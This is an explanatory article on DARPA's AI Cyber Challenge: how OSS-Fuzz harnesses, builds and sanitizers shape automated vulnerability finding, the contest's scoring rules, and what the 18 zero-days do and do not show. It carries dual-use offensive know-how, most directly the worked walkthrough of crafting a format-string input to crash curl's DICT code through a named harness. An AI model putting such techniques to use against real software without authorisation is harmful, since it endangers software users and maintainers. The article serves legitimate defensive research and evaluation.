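# Supplied harnesses and build scripts in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, and what the results show about finding zero-days

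## What a fuzzing setup contains and why it matters

The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) was a competition in automated software security that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran with the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) from 2023 to 2025. Each team built a program that looks for security flaws in real open-source software and patches them without human help during a round. Forty-two teams competed in the semifinal and seven reached the final. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that the finalists' systems spent about 143 hours on C and Java projects. The organisers had planted 63 flaws in those projects. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 of them, as well as 18 flaws that nobody had planted.

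Those 18 attract most of the interest because they were zero-days, flaws that the organisers did not plant and the software's maintainers did not know about. Every scored project came with a working build and at least one small program for feeding test input to the code, so the 18 alone don't show that a machine can find new flaws in an unfamiliar codebase unaided. How much of the work of finding a zero-day had people already done by preparing the code this way, and what do the results show about software that nobody has prepared?

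### The files of an OSS-Fuzz project

Fuzzing means running a program on very many generated inputs to find ones that make it crash or misbehave. The fuzzer, the tool that generates the inputs, does not need to understand the program, but something has to pass those inputs to the code. A compression library, for example, is a collection of functions that run only when other software calls them. A fuzzing setup therefore consists of one or more harnesses (small programs that call the code with the fuzzer's input), a build script and a build environment, often with some starting inputs.

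The standard format for such a setup comes from OSS-Fuzz, Google's free service for continuously fuzzing open-source projects. By May 2025, according to Google's *OSS-Fuzz* page, the service had helped find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects. A project's maintainers usually write the setup, but if they don't want to help, outsiders can write it and Google will host the files, as Google's *Ideal integration with OSS-Fuzz* explains.

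A project joins OSS-Fuzz by adding a directory with three configuration files. Google's *Setting up a new project* explains them with an example from Expat, a library that reads XML documents.

The first file, `Dockerfile`, describes the environment. It starts from a Google image that already contains the compiler, installs the packages the project depends on, and downloads the source code. For most projects this takes about five lines. Old C code often compiles only with certain versions of certain libraries, and whoever wrote the Dockerfile has already found out which versions work.

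`build.sh` is the build script. Expat's is about ten lines long. It configures and compiles the library, compiles one harness, links the two with a fuzzing engine, and copies a few helper files next to the result. Unlike in an ordinary build, the compiler has to add extra error checks and counters that record which parts of the code run, throughout the library. The script must therefore build the project with a compiler and flags that its developers may never have planned for.

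`project.yaml` holds metadata, such as the programming language and the addresses that receive crash reports. It can also list the sanitizers, which are compiler or runtime checks that turn silent errors into visible crashes. These checks are especially important for C. A C program that reads one byte past the end of a buffer usually gets whatever value is there and continues, so a fuzzer that watches for crashes misses the error. AddressSanitizer stops the program at the bad read and prints the location. OSS-Fuzz turns it on by default, along with UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer, which catches operations whose results the C language doesn't define. Google also recommends MemorySanitizer but leaves it off by default because it tends to raise false alarms when the libraries a project depends on lack the same instrumentation. Java prevents most memory errors, so its sanitizers check for other flaws.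 For example, AIxCC's edition of OSS-Fuzz has one that detects input that ends up inside an operating-system command. A fuzzer misses any flaw that neither trips an active sanitizer nor crashes the program by itself, however often it triggers that flaw.

A setup can also include a seed corpus and a dictionary, which are optional but help the fuzzer search. A seed corpus is a set of valid example inputs from which the fuzzer starts. For an image library, it might be a handful of small pictures in various formats. A dictionary lists byte sequences that matter in the input format, such as XML keywords.

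Once all this exists, using it takes very little work. AIxCC's version of OSS-Fuzz includes a helper program with one command each for building the environment, compiling every harness with a chosen sanitizer, checking that the harnesses work, and replaying an input to see whether it causes a crash.

### What a harness decides

Most of the thought in a setup goes into the harness. In the style of libFuzzer, the fuzzer that comes with the Clang compiler, a harness is a function with a fixed name that the fuzzer calls over and over, each time with a new array of bytes. Here is one for an invented image library:

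```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
  img_decoder *d = img_decoder_new();
  img_enable_colour_profiles(d);
  img_decode_png(d, data, size);
  img_decoder_free(d);
  return 0;
}
```

Its author chose which function to test, what format the input takes and what state to set up beforehand. The function is `img_decode_png`. The library presumably also reads GIF files and resizes pictures, but this harness will never find a flaw in that code. The harness treats all of the fuzzer's bytes as a PNG file, though another author might have used the first byte to pick an option and only the rest as the picture. Before decoding, it sets up a fresh decoder with colour profiles switched on. Without the line that switches them on, the colour-profile code might never run, and the fuzzer would then miss any flaws in it.

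LLVM's *libFuzzer* documentation adds that a harness must tolerate any input, including empty and enormous ones, and must never exit. It should also be fast and behave the same way every time on the same input. Narrow harnesses usually work better than broad ones, so a library that reads several formats should have one for each.

A small mistake in a harness can cause a crash that isn't due to a bug in the code being tested. The tutorial *Integrating fuzzing into your open source project with OSS-Fuzz* includes a harness for a function that counts the lowercase letters in a text. C marks the end of a text with a zero byte, which the fuzzer's input may not contain, so the harness copies the input into a buffer one byte longer and writes a zero at the end. Without that zero, AddressSanitizer would soon report a crash, but the bug would be in the harness, because no correct program would call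 the function that way.

The best evidence that these decisions matter comes from code that had already been fuzzed for years. In Google's *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024), the OSS-Fuzz team describes 26 new vulnerabilities in projects that had already received hundreds of thousands of hours of fuzzing. They were found after a language model wrote new harnesses or improved existing ones. One of the flaws was in OpenSSL, the encryption library that much of the internet relies on, and had probably been there for two decades. Google judges that the existing harnesses could not have found it, which would mean that running them for longer would not have helped. Another flaw, in the data-format library cJSON, was missed even though a human-written harness already tested the function that contained it. Google explains that running a line of code once does not test it under every setting and in every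 state, so a second harness for the same function can still find something new.

One challenge in the final used Apache POI, a Java library for Microsoft Office files. AIxCC's *Arch Assembly Full* page lists 17 harnesses for it, many with names that indicate a particular file format. Two of the four planted flaws were in the code for `winmail.dat`, an email attachment format that the person who wrote them describes as not especially common. One of the harnesses targets that code directly, so a system with that harness did not have to work out that the format deserved attention.

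A harness can keep finding bugs after its author has stopped working on it. In *Hack to the Future*, an account of the contest's aftermath, Woeste notes that some projects had fixed bugs before anyone reported them. She thinks this was likely because the maintainers had already received the fuzzing harnesses, which rediscovered the same bugs while the official checking was still under way.

### How a fuzzer searches

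Suppose a program rejects every file that does not begin with a particular four-byte marker, or "magic value". Four bytes can take 2<sup>32</sup> values, about 4.3 billion, so a blind guess has a 1 in 2<sup>32</sup> chance of being right, as *Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* (2026) points out for a comparison of this kind. At 10,000 guesses a second, 2<sup>32</sup> guesses take just under five days. After that many random guesses, a fuzzer still has more than a one in three chance of not having found the marker, and finding it only gets the fuzzer to the start of the real code.

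If the fuzzer gets feedback after each correct byte, it can try values for the first byte until one gets further, keep that one, and move to the second. Each byte takes at most 256 tries, so the four-byte marker takes at most 4 × 256 = 1,024, or about a tenth of a second. In general, this sort of feedback reduces the maximum number of tries for an input of *L* bytes from 256<sup>*L*</sup> to 256 × *L*, as *Fuzzing with Fast Failure Feedback* (2020) sets out. For eight bytes, that cuts the time from about 58 million years to a fifth of a second.

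Coverage-guided fuzzers get their feedback from counters that the build script had the compiler insert. Whenever an input reaches code that no earlier input has reached, the fuzzer adds it to the corpus and alters it to make later inputs. LLVM's documentation has a toy example, a function that crashes only on an input beginning with the letters "HI!". Guessing those three bytes blindly would take about 17 million tries. In the log, the fuzzer reaches new code at its 144th, 157th, 1,345th and 1,696th inputs, and the crash comes soon after the 1,832nd. That is more than the 3 × 256 tries needed to go through every value of each byte in turn, because the fuzzer alters bytes at random positions, but it is still thousands of times fewer than blind guessing would need.

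The thousand-try figure depends on the toy function testing its letters one at a time. A real program will often compare all four bytes of a marker in a single step, and then the fuzzer can't distinguish three correct bytes from none. *ROSA* (2025) describes this as a historical weakness of coverage-guided fuzzers and gives two remedies. One is to split the comparison into single-byte steps. The other is to track which input bytes feed the comparison and copy in the expected value. libFuzzer intercepts comparison instructions and uses their operands to guide its changes to the input. A dictionary containing the marker also works.

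Checksums are harder to handle. A PNG file has one for each chunk, so the decoder rejects nearly every randomly changed file. LLVM recommends making a special build, used only for fuzzing, with such checks disabled. Someone has to know that the check exists and decide that it is safe to remove, and that decision also becomes part of the setup.

Even with a working setup, a flaw can be hard to find. In June 2024, Google's engineers, who helped DARPA design the contest, tried a sample challenge that involved the Linux kernel and included a harness. After some trouble with a harness that leaked resources, they got an established fuzzer to run on it, but hours of fuzzing did not readily find the flaw unless they supplied seeds close to the answer. They blamed a complicated input format and slow execution, and suggested that a language model might write better seeds after reading the harness.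 Some flaws take far less computing to find. LLVM's page points to a tutorial on detecting Heartbleed, the OpenSSL flaw disclosed in 2014, in one second, though that excludes the time needed to choose the right function and write a harness for it.

### From a bare repository to a zero-day

We can now list the steps between an unprepared repository and a confirmed zero-day, and mark the ones a fuzzing setup already covers.

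| Stage | What the work consists of | What remains when a fuzzing setup exists |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose a target | Pick promising functions out of hundreds or thousands | Nothing, for code that the harnesses reach |
| 2. Build it with sanitizers | Find the dependencies; make the project compile with the extra checks | Nothing |
| 3. Decide which inputs an attacker controls | Trace how outside data, such as a file or a network message, gets to the function | Little, if the harness author chose well |
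| 4. Write a harness | Set up state, convert the fuzzer's bytes, call the function, clean up | Nothing |
| 5. Search for a crashing input | Run the fuzzer; write seeds; get past obstacles such as checksums | Nearly everything, though a seed corpus gives a head start |
| 6. Judge whether the crash is a real flaw | Find the cause; rule out mistakes in the harness; ask whether it matters for security | Most of it |

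The first four stages are slow when people do them. Bazalii and Fleischer (2025), in *Orion*, a paper from the chip company NVIDIA on automating this workflow, observe that running the fuzzer is typically the only automated phase and that the rest still depends on experts. Using the company's internal records, they estimate that people need about one week to choose target functions and two weeks to write harnesses, but only one hour to patch a flaw. Google's engineers gave a lower estimate in 2023. SecurityWeek quotes them as saying that it would take at least a day to match by hand what generated harnesses had done for tinyxml2, a small XML library, and several years to do the same for every project in OSS-Fuzz. But tinyxml2 already had a working build and harnesses that covered 38% of its code, so the lower estimate leaves out much of the work needed for a repository without either.

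Even people who set out to automate the whole process can easily overlook the second stage. Bazalii and Fleischer present Orion as covering fuzzing from start to finish, but its inputs include the project's compilation commands and compiler flags. The finalist systems received more complete help of this kind. In *Two-year Recap*, lkmidas, a member of one finalist team, describes each task as arriving in two archives, one with the source code and one with the OSS-Fuzz tooling to build and run it. OSS-CRS, a framework for running such systems on software outside the contest, also requires projects to be in the OSS-Fuzz format, according to OpenSSF's *Target Project Configuration* page.

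Unlike the other stages, the third can go wrong without causing any error. If a harness calls an internal function with values that no outsider could deliver, the fuzzer will produce crashes that are of no use to an attacker. The mistake shows up only at stage six, along with other kinds of false alarm. Such crashes are common enough with generated harnesses that Amusuo, Liu and colleagues built a system to filter them out (*FalseCrashReducer*, 2025). Even a crash that starts in the project's own code needs some interpretation, because the program may crash far from the faulty line, and one fault can cause several crashes that look unrelated. The maintainers also may not regard the behavior as a flaw. Under Apache POI's threat model, which Woeste quotes, users should expect any type of exception when the library processes a document, so the maintainers learn nothing new from a report that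 a strange file causes one. A harness that the maintainers wrote or approved removes part of this work, because they have already accepted its way of calling the code as legitimate.

Some invented numbers show what follows for reading the contest's results. Suppose a system finds a given flaw 80% of the time when it has a good harness for the code in question. Suppose also that the same system, starting from a bare repository, manages to produce such a harness 30% of the time. Then

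P(finds the flaw) = P(good harness) × P(finds the flaw, given a good harness) = 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24.

If a system is 80% effective when given a harness but can write a working harness for only 30% of targets, it is about 24% effective on unprepared software. A contest that supplies harnesses measures only the first rate. Two systems could therefore tie in the contest even if one is several times more effective on unprepared software because it is much better at writing harnesses.

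The multiplication assumes that the flaw can be found only through the harness. That was true by rule in the final, because DARPA's *AIxCC Procedures & Scoring Guide* (2025) defines a vulnerability as something that enables a "harness-reachable crash". Outside the contest, other methods may find it. Google's engineers mention static analysis, which examines the code without running it, as an alternative to fuzzing. A person or a language model may also notice a mistake by reading the code, then confirm it by giving the finished program a specially made file. If another method caught 10% of the flaws missed through the harness (again an invented figure), the total would rise from 24% to 31.6%.

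Both percentages can also change. A system that can test its own harnesses and try again will do better than 30%. The 80% applies to a good harness, and a hasty one that compiles but skips some necessary preparation will lower it. The figure could be higher for software that nobody has ever fuzzed, which may still contain the shallow flaws that years of OSS-Fuzz have removed elsewhere.

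## The 2024 semifinal: harnesses built for five projects

The semifinal took place in August 2024 and covered five open-source projects, which the organisers adapted for the contest. The Linux kernel, the web server Nginx, and SQLite, a database that runs inside other programs, are written in C. Jenkins, which automates building and testing software, and Apache Tika, which reads many kinds of file, are written in Java. The organisers planted 59 flaws across the five projects. For each project, they also supplied source code, a build process, tests and at least one harness.

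### The draft rules and the first objections

DARPA first described this arrangement in a draft for public comment, *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Request for Comments (RFC)* (2023). To score for a flaw, a system had to submit a proof of vulnerability (PoV), an input that triggers a sanitizer when a supplied harness passes it to the code. The draft previewed one example, a flaw from 2021 that DARPA had put back into the Linux kernel. It noted that a fairly simple query had once found the same flaw among 60 possible vulnerabilities in Linux. The query used CodeQL, a tool that searches source code for patterns, and needed no harness. In the contest, a list of 60 possible vulnerabilities would earn nothing without a PoV for one of them.

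This requirement changed how teams built their systems. Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung and other institutions, had expected the contest to favour static analysis and had begun fine-tuning language models on code. When its members learned that proving a bug required a crashing input, they turned to fuzzing. They considered the rule objective and easy to check, but thought it discouraged teams from using language models to find bugs.

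In January 2024, while preparing to compete, the security company Trail of Bits raised other objections in *Our thoughts on AIxCC's competition format*. Commercial language models had almost certainly seen published flaws in training, so if the organisers reused them, a system that scored well might do less well on new flaws. Teams would also know the projects in advance and could tune their tools to them, and the resulting systems might need a lot of manual work before they could handle other projects. Trail of Bits recommended keeping at least 65% of the challenges' source projects secret before each stage. It also worried that judges would reject correct finds because several official flaw categories overlap, and pointed out that the Linux example still lacked a harness, tests and a build.

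DARPA met some of these concerns. Its final rules, the *AIxCC Semifinal Competition (ASC) Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2024), limited flaws based on known ones to less than a third of those planted. Only two of the five projects, SQLite and Tika, were secret until the day of the semifinal. Teams already knew about Linux, Jenkins and Nginx.

### What came with each project

Each project came as a repository with a `Dockerfile`, `build.sh` and `project.yaml`. The organisers based this setup on OSS-Fuzz but changed it where the projects or the contest required. Their main addition was `run.sh`, a script that offered the same commands for every project, so a system could build the Linux kernel and a Java web application in the same way. DARPA also let systems modify the files.

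The harnesses determined which parts of the source code were relevant. DARPA kept them secret until the event and warned that they would not exercise everything in a project. *HonestCyberEval* (2024), a benchmark that reuses the Nginx challenge, reports 14 planted flaws and three harnesses. One harness took web requests, another took messages in the two protocols for reading email, and the third took messages in the protocol for sending it. Nginx is best known as a web server, so someone starting with only the source code might have spent all their time on web requests, but two of the three harnesses pointed every competitor to the mail code.

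The organisers also used each project's Git history, the record of changes to its code, to narrow the search. They replaced the real history with one very large initial commit (a saved set of changes), followed by a series of commits that they had selected or written. Only flaws from the later commits were in scope, and each commit contained at most one planted flaw. A system could therefore read those commits first instead of looking for suspicious code throughout the project, but it had to name the commit that introduced the flaw as well as the sanitizer that would catch it. In real software, relevant flaws can come from any point in the history.

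The scoring favoured patches over finds. If *V* is the number of flaws a system found and *P* its total score for patches, the central part of the formula was

*f*(*V*, *P*) = α log<sub>10</sub>(1 + *V*/α) + β*P*,

where α and β are constants. Extra finds brought less and less, while each good patch kept its full value. In an example from the draft rules, a system that found every flaw and patched none would get at most 16.6 points out of 50, less than one that found and patched a quarter of them. Two multipliers then adjusted the result, one rewarding variety in the types of flaw and the other penalising wrong submissions. Since a system could patch only flaws that it had found itself, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the rules put good patchers at a disadvantage if they were weak at finding flaws. A system that failed to get a crash through the harness got nothing for patching either.

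### The Linux example challenge

The organisers released the complete Linux example in spring 2024. AIxCC's *challenge 001 exemplar* contains version 6.1.54 of the kernel with one old flaw, CVE-2021-43267, restored. The flaw is in TIPC, a protocol that lets the computers in a cluster exchange messages. When the kernel received an encryption key over TIPC, it did not check that the sizes given in the message were consistent with each other, so a malformed message could make the kernel write past the end of the memory it had set aside.

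The kernel came with a harness written for the contest, a build script, tests, and an artificial commit history that surrounded the flawed commit with harmless ones. Four commands in `run.sh` fetched a clean copy of the source, built it with or without a patch, ran an input through a named harness, and ran the tests. Because this was practice material, the organisers added a working solution and two sample patches. Both patches removed the flaw, but one also broke the kernel's normal behaviour.

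The harness had already removed most of the difficulty of fuzzing a kernel. Programs use the Linux kernel's services through more than 400 system calls, and a kernel fuzzer normally has to choose which calls to make, in what order and with what arguments. Team Atlanta had been working on this problem before the harness appeared. It had written its own system-call fuzzer and adapted Syzkaller, the most popular fuzzer for Linux, and was analysing the calls that sample programs make.

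The contest's harness took a list of commands as input. Each command sent either a network packet or a message over netlink, a channel that programs use to configure networking in the kernel. Whoever wrote the harness had therefore chosen which part of a 20-million-line codebase to test and which entry points to use, and had defined how the fuzzer's bytes would become system calls. A competitor still had to work out what to put in the commands and in what order to send them. This was difficult because TIPC has to be running before it will accept such a message, and most malformed messages do not trigger the flaw.

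### Google's trial system

Google's engineers tried this Linux sample challenge in June 2024. Google describes its trial system as using mainly non-AI techniques, and none of the steps it lists involves a language model. OSS-Fuzz's fuzzers and sanitizers could run almost unchanged on the ordinary C and Java projects, because the challenges had the same interface. For the kernel, which needed more work, the engineers chose AFL, a coverage-guided fuzzer usually used on ordinary programs. They decided against Syzkaller because it generates its own sequences of system calls to explore the whole kernel, whereas the contest required data for one particular harness.

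To make AFL work on a kernel, they compiled Linux with coverage counters and a memory-error sanitizer and ran it in a virtual machine. They then wrote a wrapper that ran the supplied harness on each input from AFL, passed the kernel's coverage counts back to AFL, and checked the kernel's log for a sanitizer report. They could attach the same wrapper to any other kernel harness in the contest's format.

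The harness removed the need to choose a target, but the remaining search was still too hard for an ordinary fuzzer without seeds close to a crashing input. Once the system had a crashing input, the later steps were more mechanical. It could search the Git history for the commit that introduced the crash and read the sanitizer's name from the crash report. For a patch, it could undo as little of that commit as possible while the tests still passed. Google called this a brute-force approach that would probably fail whenever a fix required subtle changes.

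The engineers suggested using language models to write the seeds, to make static analysis more accurate, and to write patches and revise them after failed tests. Writing seeds this way would require an existing harness, because the model would learn the input format from the harness's code. Team Atlanta, which put most of its engineering effort into Linux, eventually got its system to find and patch the example flaw.

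Meanwhile the organisers were still changing the harness format. The Linux harness was a C program with its own input format, the Jenkins harness was a conventional fuzzing harness, and a practice project released in May used a shell script. Team Atlanta concluded that its system would need a language model to work out how each project compiled and ran. In June the organisers settled on libFuzzer for ordinary C programs and a similar fuzzer, Jazzer, for Java, keeping the special format only for Linux. According to Team Atlanta, decisions like this saved every team engineering time but made many of its own language-model components unnecessary. As a result, the semifinal no longer tested whether a system could make sense of an unfamiliar setup.

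### The results

DARPA (2024) ran nearly 40 systems on identical copies of the five projects. Each system had three machines with 64 virtual processors each, access to a fixed list of commercial language models, and no internet connection. As lkmidas remembers it, the projects came one after another, with four hours for each.

Andrew Carney, DARPA's program manager for the contest, reports in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* that the systems found 22 of the 59 planted flaws (37%) and patched 15 (25%). They also found one real flaw in the C projects and none in the Java ones. The 37% counts every flaw that at least one system found, so each system may have fallen well short of that rate. The bar for reaching the final was low. According to AIxCC, a team had to have found more than one flaw, in more than one class. No system found the other 37 planted flaws, even though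 the organisers had supplied harnesses and limited the search to recent commits.

Linux is the clearest case of a harness not being enough. Teams had months to practise on the example, and Team Atlanta believed that the semifinal used a single, similar harness. Soon after the event, Team Atlanta wrote that no system had worked properly on Linux, but DARPA reported discoveries in all five projects, and lkmidas writes that his team, 42-b3yond-6ug, was the only one to find a flaw in the kernel. His job had been to analyse kernel harnesses and derive structured input formats from them, which is close to what Google had hoped a language model might do. Time may also have been a problem. Team Atlanta said that Linux takes far longer to build and start than a project like Tika, which has about 200,000 lines, and asked for more time on large codebases in future.

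42-b3yond-6ug's system did nothing useful on one or two projects, which lkmidas attributes to build errors that the team had never tested for.

### The one real flaw

Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, found the real flaw in SQLite. The team's *Autonomously Uncovering and Fixing a Hidden Vulnerability in SQLite3 with an LLM-Based System* places it in FTS5, SQLite's full-text search module. Certain search settings consist of a name and a value. If a user gave only the name, SQLite tried to read the missing value and crashed. The team admits that human researchers might consider the bug trivial. But AIxCC Reporting (2024) told the developers on 6 August, in *Crash in FTS5 Module*, that it was in the current version of SQLite, and they fixed it the same day.

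Team Atlanta does not name the harness Atlantis used to reach the flaw. The crashing inputs it published are single SQL statements, so the harness presumably passed text to SQLite as database commands. An outsider might well have chosen the same entry point, since it is the most obvious one for a database. But the organisers supplied the harness and build, so the find is little evidence of what Atlantis would have done with the source code alone. It does partly answer Trail of Bits' worry about overtuned systems, because Team Atlanta had not known that SQLite would be in the contest. Atlantis also wrote a patch that checked for the missing value, in about 15 minutes including the build and testing.

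Team Atlanta says the discovery earned no points. The rules gave real flaws the same credit as planted ones, but only the organisers' later commits were in scope. This may explain the decision, because a flaw in SQLite's original code would have been out of scope.

Zhang and colleagues report that preparing projects this way took significant engineering effort for every repository. Besides planting the flaws, the organisers had to construct a new history for each project, fit its build to the common script, supply harnesses, and write private tests to judge the patches. The final would need more than four times as many repositories, so the organisers dropped their own format and adopted OSS-Fuzz.

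## The 2025 final: what each challenge supplied

The scored round of the final began on 26 June 2025. The organisers had dropped the Linux kernel and their own setup format, so every scored challenge was a C or Java project in the OSS-Fuzz format. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) describes what the seven finalist systems received and what they had to submit.

### What arrived with a challenge

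Each challenge began with a message from the organisers' server that gave its type and deadline and came with the project's source code and the tooling to build and run its harnesses. According to Trail of Bits' *Buckle up, Buttercup, AIxCC’s scored round is underway!*, many challenges also included functional tests so a system could check that its patch had not broken anything.

Sixteen of the 48 scored challenges were full scans, in which a system had 12 hours to search a whole codebase. The organisers modelled these on the release of a new version. The other 32 were delta scans, modelled on the merging of a proposed change. In these, a system had six hours and received a diff, a file listing the changed lines. Only flaws that the change introduced or exposed counted. DARPA's example of an exposed flaw is an old one in code that was switched off until the diff changed a setting.

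The diffs with planted flaws were short, with between 163 and 1,407 changed lines by Zhang and colleagues' count. Wireshark, which analyses network traffic, has about 4.9 million lines of code, but the diff in one of its delta scans changed only 354 lines. In such a challenge, a system had both a harness to run the program's code and a short diff to read.

Some challenges contained no planted flaw and were included only for finding zero-days. Zhang and colleagues count eight of these, but their own list shows twelve. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the data-transfer tool curl, wondered in *AIxCC curl details* (2025) whether nobody had solved one of them or whether it was a trick question. That challenge's diff has more than 51,000 changed lines, so it presumably covers a long stretch of curl's ordinary development.

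During the round, the organisers also sent out 13 reports written like the alerts of a static-analysis tool. Each gave a type of flaw and a place in the code, and a system could earn up to one point by judging whether the report was right. Five reports were false, and the other eight correctly located eight of the 63 planted flaws. Teams used the reports as leads when searching for flaws.

### From arrival to a scored PoV

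The organisers have since published descriptions of the challenges. One of them, AIxCC's *Dictionaries and leap seconds*, covers a delta scan of curl with 17 harnesses and two planted flaws.

One flaw is in curl's support for DICT, an old protocol for looking up words. The diff adds a login step and leaves in a debugging line that sends the user's name to the server. The sending function treats its text as a template, in which a code such as `%s` means "insert a value here". The new line passes the user's name as the template, so a name full of such codes makes curl look for values that were never supplied, and it can read memory it should not.

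A system would build the harnesses and notice that the diff changes the DICT code. One of the harnesses is called `curl_fuzzer_dict`. From the harness's source code, the system could learn that the input is a series of records, each with a type, a length and a value, which stand for things like the address and the user's name. It would then write an input with a DICT address and a name such as `%s%s%s%s`, run it through the harness, and see whether the program crashed. If it did, the submission would look roughly like this:

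| Field | Content in this case |
|---|---|
| Challenge | The identifier that came with the task |
| Harness | `curl_fuzzer_dict` |
| Sanitizer | AddressSanitizer, for instance |
| Engine | libFuzzer, which the organisers used for all checking |
| Architecture | `x86_64`, the only one allowed |
| Input | The bytes that cause the crash |

In the final, the system did not have to identify the faulty line or describe what an attacker could do with the flaw. The semifinal had required it to identify the commit that introduced the flaw.

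The organisers' server first checked that the submission was complete. It then tried to reproduce the crash with the same kind of tooling the competitors had, and people could review the result after the round. A crash that did not recur counted against the team's accuracy. A crash caused by a mistake in the harness earned nothing and carried no penalty.

A valid PoV was worth

2 × (0.5 + time remaining / (2 × total time))

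points. If the system sent its DICT input 90 minutes into the six-hour window, it would get 2 × (0.5 + 4.5/12) = 1.75. A patch was worth three times as much under the same formula. DARPA then multiplied a team's score for the challenge by 1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>4</sup>, where *r* is the share of its submissions that were accurate. A team that was wrong half the time still kept about 94% of its points, so the rules left room for some guessing. If several inputs triggered the same flaw, only the last one scored.

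Five of the seven teams scored at least one PoV in this challenge. The second flaw, in the FTP (file-transfer protocol) code, was meant to be much harder. When curl prints a file's last-modified time, the planted code looks up the seconds in a table that runs from 0 to 59. During a leap second the value is 60, and curl reads past the end of the table. Triggering the flaw required knowledge of leap seconds, a correct FTP exchange, and one of the very few timestamps that work.

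The input also had to set a flag that the organisers had added to the harness for this flaw. The public version of the harness lacks that flag, so it presumably could not have triggered the flaw. In this case, the organisers had altered an existing way into the program to fit the flaw they wanted systems to find.

### The definition of a vulnerability

All of this follows from the rule defining a vulnerability as something that enables a "harness-reachable crash". The rule both helped and hindered the systems.

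The supplied harnesses helped because every flaw that could score was reachable from at least one of them, so a system could ignore code that no harness reached. Some flaws were reachable from more than one harness. AIxCC's *Littoral Bonsai* describes a flaw in systemd, the Linux service manager, that at least three harnesses could trigger.

The list of harnesses could also point competitors to code they might not have searched first. AIxCC's *decoration contrast* covers a full scan of the compression library XZ, with three harnesses for decompressing data and one for compressing it. The planted flaw was reachable through the compression harness, although someone attacking XZ would probably start with decompression, because attackers can send people compressed files.

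Unlike the semifinal, the final also accepted crashes that a sanitizer had not caused. According to lkmidas, inputs that made the program run too long or use too much memory counted too. Those can be real problems in a server that processes untrusted files, but many maintainers would not call them vulnerabilities.

A system got no credit for finding a flaw that no harness reached. The organisers' description of curl mentions SFTP, a protocol for secure file transfer, but none of the 17 harnesses has SFTP in its name. Unless the general harness, `curl_fuzzer`, covered it, a system could have found a serious flaw in the SFTP code and received no credit. Systems also got no credit for flaws that never cause a crash, such as a login check that accepts the wrong password.

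Noticing a flaw was not enough, even in reachable code. Taesoo Kim of Team Atlanta, which won the final, told OpenSSF that locating a bug in source code and constructing an input that triggers it are "completely different" tasks, and that people underestimate how hard the second is.

For another curl challenge, AIxCC's *Very Normal, Everything Is Fine V3*, the organisers invented a protocol in which curl scrambles some data from the server in several steps and expects the server to send back the result of each. One step combines every byte with a fixed value, and the next adds a number and shifts the bits. A flaw at the end of this exchange makes curl crash. A real server could easily trigger the crash because it could compute each reply during the exchange. A harness input is a fixed file, so a system had to work out the whole conversation in advance. No team scored a PoV, but one scored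 a patch.

So the harness made this flaw harder to demonstrate than it would have been for a real attacker. One system evidently analyzed the code well enough to repair the flaw, but a count based only on PoVs would list it as missed by every system.

Unlike the semifinal, the final allowed teams to score with a patch submitted without a PoV, and three teams built systems that could do this. But the patch still had to stop a crash that another team or the organisers had produced. If a system read the code, found a real flaw that nobody had managed to trigger, and fixed it correctly, its patch would count as an inaccurate submission.

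The organisers planted only flaws that a harness could reach, so unreachable code does not lower the results for planted flaws, though those results may omit some flaws that systems noticed but could not trigger. The zero-day count is more likely than the planted-flaw results to understate what the systems noticed.

### Twenty-four projects and 301 harnesses

The scored challenges came from 24 repositories, 14 in C and 10 in Java, with 301 harnesses between them. Zhang and colleagues' listing shows that the harnesses were spread unevenly. The last column below gives the lines of code per harness.

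| Project | What it does | Lines of code | Harnesses | Lines per harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nDPI | Identifies types of network traffic | 136,000 | 55 | 2,500 |
| Wireshark | Analyses network traffic | 4,901,000 | 47 | 104,000 |
| systemd | Manages services on Linux | 740,000 | 47 | 16,000 |
| curl | Transfers data over many protocols | 240,000 | 17 | 14,000 |
| XZ | Compresses data | 41,000 | 4 | 10,000 |
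| dav1d | Decodes AV1 video | 261,000 | 1 | 261,000 |
| Dicoogle | Stores and indexes medical images | 21,000 | 1 | 21,000 |

Three of these projects and the encryption library OpenSSL, which had 30 harnesses, account for 179 of the 301. Eight projects had one each.

A large number of harnesses did not make a challenge easy, because a system given 55 of them had to divide its computers among them. The ratio in the table also does not show how much code a harness can reach. One harness may be enough for dav1d, since a video decoder does most of its work in response to a single call. Dicoogle does several different jobs, so its one harness probably reaches only part of the code, and the rules excluded flaws in the rest.

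Each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for commercial language models, or about $2,800 per scored challenge. lkmidas recalls the semifinal's budgets as hundreds of times smaller. Team Atlanta spent about $103,000 of its $135,000, and five of the other six teams spent less than half of theirs, so money usually wasn't what kept a system from finding more.

### Projects added to OSS-Fuzz for the contest

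Some projects had no fuzzing setup when the organisers chose them. The organisers first listed open-source software that matters to healthcare and critical infrastructure, then worked with Google's OSS-Fuzz team to add the listed projects that the service did not yet support. Zhang and colleagues report this but do not name the projects or the people who wrote the harnesses.

The most likely candidates are the medical projects. AIxCC's *dcm4che* and *Dicoogle* give the importance of DICOM, the standard format for medical images, as a reason for choosing those two projects. Both had a single harness, as did a third medical project, Google's healthcare-data-harmonization. A project that had only just joined OSS-Fuzz might well have one harness, but the widely used Java library Log4j also had only one, so this is a guess.

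The harnesses were finished before any finalist system received the code, so the contest did not test the work of writing them. The organisers did not publish how long that work took or how often it failed, which would have let readers compare it with the cost of the search that followed.

### What teams could prepare in advance

Teams could practise on public software because the final used a public format. AIxCC released its own edition of OSS-Fuzz, guaranteed that the final's challenges would be compatible with it, and advised teams to test their systems on the public projects it contained.

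42-b3yond-6ug, whose system had failed on unfamiliar builds in the semifinal, collected more than 200 bugs in over 80 projects from public vulnerability records to practice on. Some were useless because the projects were listed as C but were really C++, or would build only from the copy of the source code that came with OSS-Fuzz. Still, the collection came with builds and harnesses, and a team preparing for arbitrary software would have had nothing comparable.

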